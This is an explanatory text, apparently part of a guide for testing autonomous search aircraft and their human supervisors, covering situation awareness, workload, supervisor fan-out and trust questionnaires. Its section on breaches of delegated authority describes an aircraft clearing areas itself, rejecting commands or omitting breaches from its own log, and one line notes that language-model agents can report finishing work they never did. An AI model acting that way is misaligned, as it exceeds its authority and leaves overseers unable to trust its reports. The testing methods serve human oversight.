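The most useful questions are about unusual combinations of modes and commands. For example, a trainer could have asked Patriot tactical directors what an order of "ready" would do in automatic mode.

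An operator can predict the system's action correctly for the wrong reason. She might expect the aircraft to turn for home because she thinks it has finished the search, when the real reason is that its battery is low. She will then be wrong the next time the battery runs low before the search is finished. Testers can also ask operators for their reasons, but a person then has to judge the answers. Even an operator who correctly predicts a bad action may have no way to stop it.

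### Situation awareness and the freeze method

Foreseeing what comes next is also one of the three levels of situation awareness. Military programmes often require a new system to maintain or improve its users' situation awareness. But *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that operational tests have no single standard way to measure it, and that some programmes measure it poorly.

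One widely used method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), devised by the engineer Mica Endsley. Testers work out what the operator needs to know in each phase of a mission and turn it into questions. They then run a simulated mission, freeze it without warning, and hide the displays. The operator answers a few of the questions from memory before the simulation resumes, and the testers later compare her answers with the recorded state of the simulation.

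For the search aircraft, researchers might ask the operator how much battery is left (perception), which parts of the forest nobody has reviewed (understanding), and when the aircraft will turn for home if nothing changes (projection). According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, questions should be clear and relevant to the operator's awareness, and their answers should be easy to mark right or wrong. Questions asked at random moments also reveal differences between conditions better than questions asked at the end.

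In a flight simulator experiment reported in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions on paper, in batches of four to eight, during six freezes of up to five minutes each. They had to turn to the right to write, so that they could not see the flight displays. Each person's score was the total number of correct answers. A single total can hide the most important weakness, because an operator who knows every altitude and battery level but has no idea what the aircraft will do next can still get a respectable score. Testers of an autonomous system should therefore report the three levels of situation awareness separately.

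The main objection is that the freeze changes what it is meant to measure. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a description of the method, quotes Sarter and Woods (1995), who wrote that halting the simulation is "likely to disturb the very phenomena the investigator wishes to observe". An operator asked to recall the battery level may watch it more closely afterward. The pause may also give her time to think that she would not have in flight.

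Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), replied with evidence from two studies indicating that the interruptions were not intrusive. Reviewers still disagree. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, suggests this is partly because they mean different things by "intrusive". Some looked at whether freezes affect performance and workload, and others at whether they affect awareness itself or disrupt safety-critical work in real settings.

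Both sides could be right. If one group flies with freezes and another without, and both find the same number of hikers, the freezes probably did not harm performance, but the questions may still have taught the first group what to watch. Testers can check this by varying the questions and seeing whether answers improve on the topics already asked about.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), testers ask the operator questions while the work continues. This suits live trials better than freezing the task, which is impossible with a real aircraft in flight, but every question takes some of the operator's attention away from the mission.

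Awareness scores cannot replace performance scores. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. An operator can know exactly what is going wrong but lack the time or authority to correct it, or can succeed with little awareness because the aircraft made no errors.

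### Workload and the NASA Task Load Index

An operator may do everything in the specification and still be close to exhaustion. The best-known measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and her own performance. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number means she thinks she did badly.

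There are two common ways to combine the ratings. The simpler is to average them. In the original version, the operator also compares the six items in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. There are 15 pairs, and each item's weight is the number of times she picks it. Suppose she gives these ratings and weights after a search:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
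| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The plain average is 50, and the weighted average is about 65 (980 / 15). Both are legitimate, but comparing a plain score from one trial with a weighted score from another can show a difference in workload that does not exist.

The index does not define a score above which work becomes unsafe. Its scores are more useful for comparisons, such as between two displays or between the search and confirmation phases. Comparing phases requires separate ratings for each. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* points out that people usually fill in such scales after the task, so the ratings miss changes from moment to moment. A mission with fifty quiet minutes and two frantic ones may get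 a moderate score, even though the operator is most likely to make a mistake during the frantic minutes.

A low workload score can also be a bad sign, because a bored operator may stop paying attention. This is a reason to read workload alongside the intervention and awareness scores. An operator with low workload has capacity to spare if they catch the injected faults, but may have stopped following what the system is doing if they miss them.

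Another approach is to give the operator a second task and measure how much of it she completes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), suggest mental arithmetic, reading email or counting birds along a robot's route. If she does more of the second task with a new display, and the robot performs at least as well as before, the display has probably freed some of her attention. This measure is more objective than a rating, although the second task can interfere with the first.

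### How many systems one person can supervise

Workload limits how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich call this limit the fan-out and calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level.

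Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an aircraft can run unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is (90 + 30) / 30 = 4. The operator spends 30 seconds on the first aircraft, then 30 on each of the other three. When she finishes with the fourth, the first has been alone for 90 seconds and needs her again.

To measure neglect time, testers can give a robot random starting points and goals, and time how long it makes useful progress by itself. The result depends on the terrain and on what performance they count as acceptable. Designers can also raise neglect time without making the robot more useful. For example, a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so it has a longer neglect time, but it also takes longer to do the job.

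Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004) and found that neglect times measured in advance were too long. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they often gave robots short, safe goals because they did not trust them to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood got better predictions by measuring how long robots stayed active between commands in actual use. Fan-out therefore depends partly on the supervisor. If she distrusts reliable aircraft and checks each one every 45 seconds, she can't supervise as many as their design would allow.

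Interaction time is harder to measure because the supervisor spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two parts are likely to take longer as the fleet grows, so an interaction time measured with one aircraft will probably be too short for four.

Researchers can also measure fan-out directly instead of calculating it. They can add robots until the team's results stop improving, which takes many trials. Or they can give the operator more robots than she can handle and count how many are active on average. In both cases, the task has to be big enough to occupy the added robots. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot will not help, however good the operator is.

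#### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula assumes that the aircraft ask for help in turn. In practice two may need the operator at once, and one has to wait. An aircraft may also wait because she has not noticed that it has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

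With no waiting, the example still gives 4. With 30 seconds of waiting it gives 90 / 60 + 1 = 2.5, and with 60 seconds it gives 2.

Cummings and Mitchell then measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences, using one of four levels of decision support. These ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone did one session with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

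Lost awareness caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. These waits averaged about 264 seconds, against 35 seconds for waits in a queue. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. The fall was smallest with the most automated version, but operators still left aircraft waiting even though they only had to veto bad actions.

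The software highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested ways to relieve them, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected aircraft that already had problems. A tester who measured only schedule quality might have approved the software.

The comparison between levels of support is weak because each level had only three people, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. Their measure of lost awareness is also indirect. The software counted time as lost awareness if an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so it would count someone who was thinking about the problem as unaware of it. The percentages are less certain than the general point that the original formula gives an upper limit and real capacity is lower.

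An operator at the limit has no free time, even without any waiting. In the example, each aircraft takes a quarter of her time, so four take all of it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard she could supervise two of these aircraft (50 per cent) but not three (75 per cent). An agent-based simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

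In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people use either four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Results were significantly worse in the missions with eight drones. But those missions also covered almost twice the area, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra drones from that of the extra area. It also doesn't show at what number between four and eight results start to get worse. Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research that put the practical limit at four.

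#### Three air taxis and one supervisor

Companies have a financial reason to want each supervisor to manage more systems. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, announced on 15 July that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor on the ground managed three autonomous aircraft (Wisk, 2026). AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that the company considers this ratio essential to making air taxis affordable. NASA is studying remote supervision as a response to growing cargo demand, operating costs and limits on the supply of pilots, according to Ryan's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (2026).

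Wisk and NASA connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to NASA's air traffic control simulator. The simulated aircraft flew instrument routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic. Air traffic controllers used their existing tools and procedures and spoke directly to Wisk's supervisors. The scenarios included routine flights and contingencies. The teams recorded supervisors' situation awareness, workload, task delays, and how quickly they responded to calls. They measured workload with NASA-TLX and the Bedford Workload Scale, a ten-point scale based on the operator's spare capacity.

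These measures are sensible and cover most of what can reduce fan-out. But Wisk's announcement doesn't give results for any of them, the number of supervisors who took part, or a pass mark, so outsiders can't check its claim that the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio. The most informative results would be how long the second aircraft waited when two needed help at once, and whether the supervisor noticed it. AIN adds that Wisk did not say when the work might move from simulation to flight.

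A fixed ratio of aircraft to operators may also be the wrong thing to look for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes a NASA-sponsored working group that studies how several operators could share a larger fleet. Operators might hand an aircraft to a colleague for landing, or when a fault makes it more demanding. Sharing could reduce queues, but it adds handovers, which the fan-out formula doesn't include. One subgroup is developing simulations to estimate when operators must intervene. Those estimates would give testers a better basis for staffing than an average interaction time.

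### Actions outside delegated authority

An aircraft can find the hiker quickly, with a relaxed and well-informed operator, and still exceed its authority. Suppose it marks a patch of forest as clear, which only the operator may do, and the patch really is empty. This would improve its score on every measure of success. Testers therefore need a separate count of actions outside delegated authority, including harmless and even helpful ones. Wojton and colleagues come close to this with "role clarity", which includes staying within one's role, but they give no method for scoring it.

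Testers count the system's breaches by comparing the log of its actions with the delegation table. They need to know which phase applied at each moment and what the operator had approved or objected to by then, because the aircraft has the authority to circle a flagged spot only until she objects. A breach still counts if she approves it afterwards, but testers may want to note the approval, since frequent approvals may mean the table is too strict. Testers count the operator's own breaches, such as clearing forest without opening the recording, separately because they need different remedies.

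The basic measure is the number of breaches per mission. Each breach also needs a severity grade. The scale below is invented, and a real programme would have to define its own.

| Grade | Definition | Search aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect on people or on the mission | Strays 510 m from the approved route when the limit is 500 m |
| 2 | The operator has to correct it, and can | Leaves its search line after she has objected |
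| 3 | Could lead to death, injury or a failed mission | Marks forest as clear by itself |
| 4 | Removes her means of seeing or stopping what it does | Rejects her commands with the link up, or stops recording its actions |

Testers should grade a breach by what it could plausibly have caused, not by what happened. Otherwise the same action by the aircraft, clearing a patch of forest, would be graded harmless if the patch was empty and grave if the hiker was in it. Because grading takes judgement, two people should grade each breach independently and compare their answers.

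Suppose the aircraft commits 12 breaches in 240 missions, or 0.05 per mission. Nine are grade 1, two are grade 2 and one is grade 3. The average grade is 1.3, which seems reassuringly low even though one breach could have killed someone. It is better to report a rate for each grade. A software update that halves the total but adds a second grade 3 breach may well have made the aircraft more dangerous.

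The breach rate depends heavily on the missions. An aircraft can't misuse a lost link if the link never drops, so a low rate may only mean that the tests were easy. Testers can create situations in which the aircraft could exceed its authority to help finish its task, such as by following a promising heat source just outside the approved area. They can then report breaches per opportunity as well as per mission. They also need a record that the system can't alter, such as one kept by a separate tracking device, because the system's own log may leave out the most serious breaches.

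Like a short run of passed trials, a count of zero breaches does not by itself show that the breach rate is low. Testers would need about 3,000 independent missions without a breach to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

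## Asking supervisors how far they trust the system

Logs of interventions and breaches record what an operator did, but not how much she trusts the aircraft. Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask her. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, count more than 60 questionnaires on trust in automation, robots and computers, and warn that their quality varies widely. They advise testers to decide first what they want to know. A questionnaire that gives one score can show whether an operator trusts the system, while one that gives several can help explain why.

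### How a trust questionnaire is built and checked

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements, or items, such as "I can trust the system". Supervisors mark how strongly they agree with each one, often on a scale from 1 to 7, and testers average the marks. Several items usually work better than one, because people interpret any single statement differently and averaging cancels out some of those differences.

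Developers of a trust questionnaire define trust, write items that match the definition, and try them on a large group. A checklist in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) sets a minimum of ten people per item. The page is part of a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction. The developers then check three things.

The first is the factor structure. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another, the same underlying attitude may explain both answers. Researchers use factor analysis to find the smallest number of these attitudes, called factors, that accounts for the correlations between answers. They use exploratory analysis to find how the statements group together, and confirmatory analysis to test a grouping they chose beforehand.

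Another check is internal consistency, or how closely the items go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.92, and researchers generally regard anything above 0.8 as good. But a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure only one thing. Suppose seven items measure trust and five measure distrust, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.35 between the groups (after reversing the distrust scores). The average over all 66 pairs is about 0.51, so alpha is still 0.93.

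Finally, the developers vary how well the system works and see whether the scores change. This check is only valid if the participants can notice the difference.

### The twelve statements by Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in a journal in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report for the US Air Force, describes how the scale was developed. Seven graduate students in English or linguistics helped narrow a long list of words to 96. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people judged how similar 30 of the words were, comparing them in pairs, which took 435 comparisons each. Only ten of these 30 people made the comparisons with machines in mind. The researchers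 sorted the words into groups by similarity and wrote a statement for each group.

The first five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings for the five negative statements, so that 2 becomes 6, and average all twelve.

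This procedure showed what people associate with the word "trust", but the participants weren't rating a machine they had just used. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said that researchers still had to validate it, for example by checking that scores fall when a system gets worse. Many researchers used it before that was done. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database gave it 46 per cent on their checklist, partly because it's unclear whether anyone had tested the finished statements. They gave 62 per cent to the Trust in Automation questionnaire and 77 per cent to a scale for human-robot trust (HRI Scale Database, 2024). The percentages measure how carefully the developers built and documented a scale, so a low score doesn't prove that the scale fails in use.

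Some of the items are odd, though. Familiarity with the system counts toward the trust score, so an operator who has spent a year with a bad detector raises her score by saying she is very familiar with it.

The scale's scores may also be too high. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings, and identified at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The order of the items is a possible cause, since respondents read five negative statements about the system before any favourable one, and a merely adequate system may then look good. Testers can shuffle the statements for each person. Such a bias does less harm when testers compare two displays using the same form than when they take a score of 5 to mean that operators trust the system.

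Researchers often alter the scale in other ways. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily invalidate it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications on trust in AI, researchers change the wording of the questionnaires they use, usually without checking them again.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

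Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension, which would mean that one score is enough to measure both. The closer people rated a word to trust, the further others rated it from distrust, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in an online experiment. Each person watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. One of the systems worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the twelve items, with "AI" in place of "system". The researchers then compared a model with one factor against a model with separate factors for trust and distrust.

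| Measure of fit | Good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (misfit, allowing for the model's complexity) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (typical gap between actual and predicted correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement over assuming unrelated items) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A two-factor model fit clearly better, though its RMSEA still did not meet the standard. Internal consistency was high for both the trust items (0.94) and the distrust items (0.88).

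Across responses, trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, much weaker than the 1998 figure. Part of the gap comes from measurement error, because items that aren't perfectly consistent weaken the correlation. Dividing by √(0.94 × 0.88) corrects for this and gives about −0.77. More importantly, the two studies correlated different things. Jian and colleagues compared words, using ratings averaged over many people, and showed that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings. Scharowski and colleagues compared people's attitudes to a system they had just watched, and a person can feel some trust and some distrust toward the same system.

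The wording of the items could also explain the second factor. All the distrust items are negative and nearly all the trust items are positive. People sometimes misread or skim negative statements, which alone can make the negative items cluster together. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but say there are theoretical reasons to separate the two attitudes. They also found that positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If trust and distrust were simple opposites, the two correlations would have been about the same size. But positively worded questions about feelings and trust may also correlate because of their shared wording, so this evidence doesn't rule out a wording effect.

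McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors, in two studies of 270 people each. But they averaged all twelve items, partly because alpha was 0.94. As the example with two groups of items shows, alpha can be high even when a scale measures two things. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report one average for items 1 to 5 and another for items 6 to 12. This seems safer, because anyone can combine the two scores later.

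Separate scores can reveal a difference that matters to testers. Suppose a new search operator has an average of 3 on the trust items and 2.6 on the distrust items, because she knows little about the aircraft. An experienced colleague has 5 and 5.4, because she relies on the detector over open grass and has seen it miss people under trees. Both get an overall score of 4:

(7 × 3 + 5 × (8 − 2.6)) / 12 = 4

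(7 × 5 + 5 × (8 − 5.4)) / 12 = 4

The new operator needs experience with the aircraft, while her colleague may already be well calibrated.

The colleague's answers look contradictory only because the form covers the whole aircraft. If testers asked her about open grass and forest separately, she might give high trust and low distrust for one and the reverse for the other. In a presentation of pilot results, *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, Lee (2025) reports that tying questions to a particular machine and task made the answers easier to interpret. The pilot is weak evidence because some participants seem to have copied and pasted their responses. Even so, testers need specific answers to judge calibration on each task.

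### TOAST: understanding and performance

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has only nine items. Four cover understanding, such as whether the operator knows the system's limitations, and five cover performance, such as whether she thinks it works consistently. Testers average each group separately.

According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), the Institute for Defense Analyses developed TOAST because defence researchers had previously inferred trust from whether people relied on a system. A conference abstract in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting* (2019) gives another reason. Older scales attribute intentions to fairly simple machines, and questions such as how "underhanded" a heat detector is are hard to answer. This annoyed operators and led to poor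 data. The older wording may suit language-model agents better, since they can report finishing work they never did.

The developers tested TOAST on one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample. In both, the items formed the two expected groups, and the scores predicted answers to questionnaires on related subjects. These results are a reasonable start, but they compare questionnaire answers only with other questionnaire answers.

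The two scores are useful when they differ. An operator with scores of 6 for performance and 2 for understanding thinks the aircraft works but can't say why or when it might stop working. She may be at risk of over-reliance, and training on the detector's limits would help her more than another successful demonstration.

The understanding score measures only how well the operator thinks she understands the system. The Patriot tactical director in Hawley's account, who misjudged his own "ready" order, might have given himself the highest score. Testers can check the score by asking operators to predict the system's next action. A high score with poor predictions suggests that the operator wrongly believes she understands the system.

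### A three-item scale for AI

Twelve questions, or even nine, take too long in the middle of a task. McGrath and colleagues therefore cut the older scale down to three, which they call the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS):

- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

They chose items that agreed closely with the rest of the scale and with people's stated intention to follow the system's advice. They then tested the short version in two further studies, with 182 and 180 people. Participants read about an AI assistant that performed well or badly, or that acted with high or low integrity, and filled in either the short or the full scale. Participants rated the better assistant higher on both versions. The two versions also predicted intentions about equally well, with standardised coefficients of 0.75 for the short scale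 and 0.83 for the full one in the study of performance.

The short scale's alpha was 0.97, which is almost too high. By the formula above, three items can reach that value only if their average correlation is about 0.92, so they ask nearly the same question. This makes the score consistent but narrow, so the scale would be a poor way to find out why an operator's trust has dropped.

Predicting intentions is also an easy test, because each participant answered both sets of questions within minutes, about an assistant they had only read about and would never have to use. McGrath and colleagues say researchers should repeat the work with actual behaviour.

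### How small a difference a score can show

In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the average trust score was 4.57 out of 7 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one. For the car, the averages were 4.10 and 2.06. Scores on the twelve items therefore differ clearly between a working system and a failing one. McGrath and colleagues found similarly large differences for written descriptions of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and a medical app.

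A supervisor of a real system faces a harder problem, because its errors won't be as obvious as a claim that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The search detector might find 95 per cent of people over grass and 85 per cent over scrub, and testers would like to know whether operators' trust follows that difference. None of these experiments tested differences that small, and their participants watched or read about systems without supervising them. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) adds that surveys developed for human teams or for ordinary automation may miss what is particular to teams that combine humans and autonomous agents. Survey items that worked with videos may therefore not pick up changes in a working team.

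Detecting small differences in trust also requires many operators. The trust scores in Scharowski and colleagues' four groups had a standard deviation of about 1.3. With that spread, testers would need about 108 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference (16 × 1.3² / 0.5²). Most trials with trained operators are much smaller. Testers need fewer operators if each one rates both conditions, because this removes stable differences between people from the comparison.

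McGrath and colleagues found that people who generally trust machines also tended to give the AI systems higher scores, though this pattern was less consistent when the system performed badly. A general tendency to trust other people mostly made no difference. Testers can measure an operator's general trust in machines before the trial so that they don't mistake it for a response to the aircraft.

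### Repeated ratings during a mission

Like a workload rating, a trust questionnaire given at the end of a mission doesn't record how trust changed during the mission, and the supervisor's answers may depend too much on the last few minutes.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) shows how trust ratings change from one event to the next. 75 people each completed 40 trials, in which they tried to recognise a picture they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and gave a final answer. After each trial, they marked their trust on a sliding scale. Their ratings showed outcome bias, in which people judge the aid partly by how the trial ended, and a contrast effect, in which they judge it against their own unaided answer. An operator's trust can therefore change even if the quality of the advice stays the same.

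With the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), the supervisor rates her trust from 1 to 5 at short intervals during a mission. Hartzler and colleagues introduced it in their tornado rescue simulation. Scielzo and Lin (2025) report in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* that the ratings in that simulation were related to whether operators followed the system's recommendations, checked them or rejected them. This supports the measure, although people can follow advice they doubt.

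#### Fighter pilots and uncrewed aircraft

Scielzo and Lin then tried CONS in an F-16 simulator. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences while supervising four simulated uncrewed aircraft through a tablet in the cockpit.

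Every mission had five radar tracks, which could be real targets or decoys. The uncrewed aircraft combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each track, and participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open and check the data from each aircraft. After each decision, a message showed whether they had been right. They could rate their trust on the tablet at any time, and the rating panel blinked if 45 seconds passed without a rating.

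The experimenters controlled how often the recommendations were correct. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions with mostly or entirely good recommendations, and 2.37 in the two with mostly or entirely bad ones. This large difference shows that people can give usable ratings while flying a demanding mission.

These averages come from a version of CONS that gives more weight to ratings made soon after a message that a decision was right or wrong. The weighting helps detect reactions to feedback, but real supervisors often get no such message, or get it too late. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado learned of its error only after firing. The experiment shows that trust falls when people are told about mistakes, but it doesn't show whether trust also falls when the mistakes go unannounced.

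Scielzo and Lin also compared CONS with the Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction, a questionnaire that Schaefer published in 2016. In the version they used, participants rated 12 items from 0 to 100 after each mission, including the system's dependability, predictability and consistency. Some of the positive items had correlations with each other as high as 0.98, so the researchers combined them into one score. Its correlation with average CONS was 0.59, which means the two measures share about a third of their variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35). This suggests that they overlap but can't replace each other. The evidence is weaker than the 82 data points in the analysis might suggest, because they came from at most 28 people, and several missions by one person are not independent.

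Two of the paper's conclusions need more caution. Scielzo and Lin write in their discussion that both trust measures were related to performance, but their results report no significant relationship for CONS. Scores on the robot questionnaire did correlate with correct identification of tracks (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48). These correlations don't show that trust improved performance, because good recommendations would raise both trust and the number of correct decisions.

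They also conclude that first impressions persisted, and that trust did not change much when accuracy changed within a mission. According to the text, one mission began with three bad recommendations and ended with two good ones, while another began with three good and ended with two bad. Average trust was higher in the second mission, but that mission also had more good recommendations in total, so the order may not have mattered. The paper's design table gives different sequences for two of the four missions, which makes the claim even harder to judge. A clearer test would give two groups equal numbers of good and bad recommendations in opposite orders and compare their ratings at each step.

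Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, the training company that funded the study, and Scielzo helped develop CONS. An independent team should repeat the test before a programme adopts the measure.

### The area under the trust curve

Repeated ratings give a curve for each operator, and researchers often want a single number to compare. A common choice is the area under the trust curve. They plot the ratings against time, join them with straight lines, and add up the area beneath. For ratings *T* at times *t*, each stretch between two ratings adds:

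(*T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub>) / 2 × (*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose the search operator rates her trust four times in ten minutes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The detector flags a sheep as a person soon after the second rating.

| Minute | Rating | Area since the last rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 4 | (4 + 4) / 2 × 4 = 16 |
| 6 | 2 | (4 + 2) / 2 × 2 = 6 |
| 10 | 4 | (2 + 4) / 2 × 4 = 12 |

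Dividing the total of 34 by the ten minutes gives an average of 3.4, which testers can compare with missions of other lengths. A single rating at the end would have been 4 and missed the drop. The area also accounts for uneven spacing between ratings. If an operator enters six ratings in the minute after a fault and hardly any before it, a plain average would mostly reflect that minute.

The straight lines are a guess about how the operator's trust changed between ratings. If it fell to 2 immediately after the rating at minute 4, the true area is 32. More frequent ratings would reduce this uncertainty but interrupt her more often.

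The area also doesn't show how trust changed over time. An operator whose trust rises steadily from 1 to 5 over ten minutes has an area of 30, and so does one whose trust falls steadily from 5 to 1. The rise may come from getting used to a good system, and the fall from losing confidence in a bad one. A larger area isn't necessarily better, because an operator should trust a detector less if it has started to fail. Testers should therefore keep the whole curve and mark on it what the system did and what the operator could see.

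### What a rating cannot show

A trust score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular level of reliability, so it cannot be read as 67 per cent just because 5 lies two-thirds of the way from 1 to 7. One supervisor may choose 5 because she expects 19 of every 20 flags to be correct but worries about the twentieth. Another may expect only 14 to be correct but choose 5 because she checks them all anyway. A scale from 0 to 100 looks more like a percentage but has the same problem unless supervisors are told what the number counts.

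Testers can ask a more exact question, such as how many of the next 20 people under trees the detector will find. The answer is in the same units as the detector's record, but it measures expected reliability, which is only part of trust. An operator might expect the detector to find 18 of the 20 and still refuse to declare a forest clear based on the detector alone, because the two people it misses could die.

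Ratings also capture only what people are aware of and willing to say. A soldier whose unit teaches crews to trust the system may hesitate to report doubts on a form that her commander will read. Keeping answers confidential helps. Long surveys also tire people, and Razin and Alexander warn that too many questions lower the quality of the answers. They recommend short surveys during tasks and longer ones before, after or between missions, together with measures of behaviour and bodily reactions.

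Finally, asking operators about their trust may change their answers. McGrath and colleagues note that a 12-item scale interrupts the work and may influence how people interact with the AI. A panel that blinks every 45 seconds takes less time to answer but interrupts more often. It reminds the operator that the aircraft might be untrustworthy, and she may start checking flags that she would otherwise have accepted. Her ratings would then reflect closer supervision than she will give when she flies without the panel. Testers can measure this effect by leaving the panel off for half of the operators and comparing how often each half checks the detector's work.

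## Inferring trust from behaviour and body signals

The aircraft's software can record every button the operator presses without interrupting her, as a questionnaire would. Testers can look for signs of trust in that record and, with extra sensors, in her gaze or heart rate. None of this measures trust directly, so someone has to interpret each act or signal, and most have more than one plausible meaning.

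### What an operator's actions may mean

In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) chose behaviours to log during an hour-long simulated search and rescue mission, in which one person works with drones and ground vehicles. They derived ten behaviours that might show trust from 38 earlier papers that had measured it without interrupting people. For example, they count accepting a machine's request for help as a sign of trust, and repeatedly opening the menu that shows a machine's mistakes, or sending it a "nudge" to work faster or more carefully, as signs of doubt.

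The table applies the same idea to the search aircraft, with a rival explanation for each act.

| Logged act | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a flag without opening the picture | She trusts the detector | She has no time to look |
| Opens the picture before accepting | She has some doubts | Her procedure requires a check |
| Rejects a flag | She distrusts the detector | The picture plainly shows a sheep |
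| Takes manual control | She distrusts the aircraft's flying | A witness has just radioed in a sighting elsewhere |
| Watches the feed for a long time | She expects mistakes | She has nothing else to do |
| Gives a task back to the aircraft | Her trust has recovered | Another task needs her |

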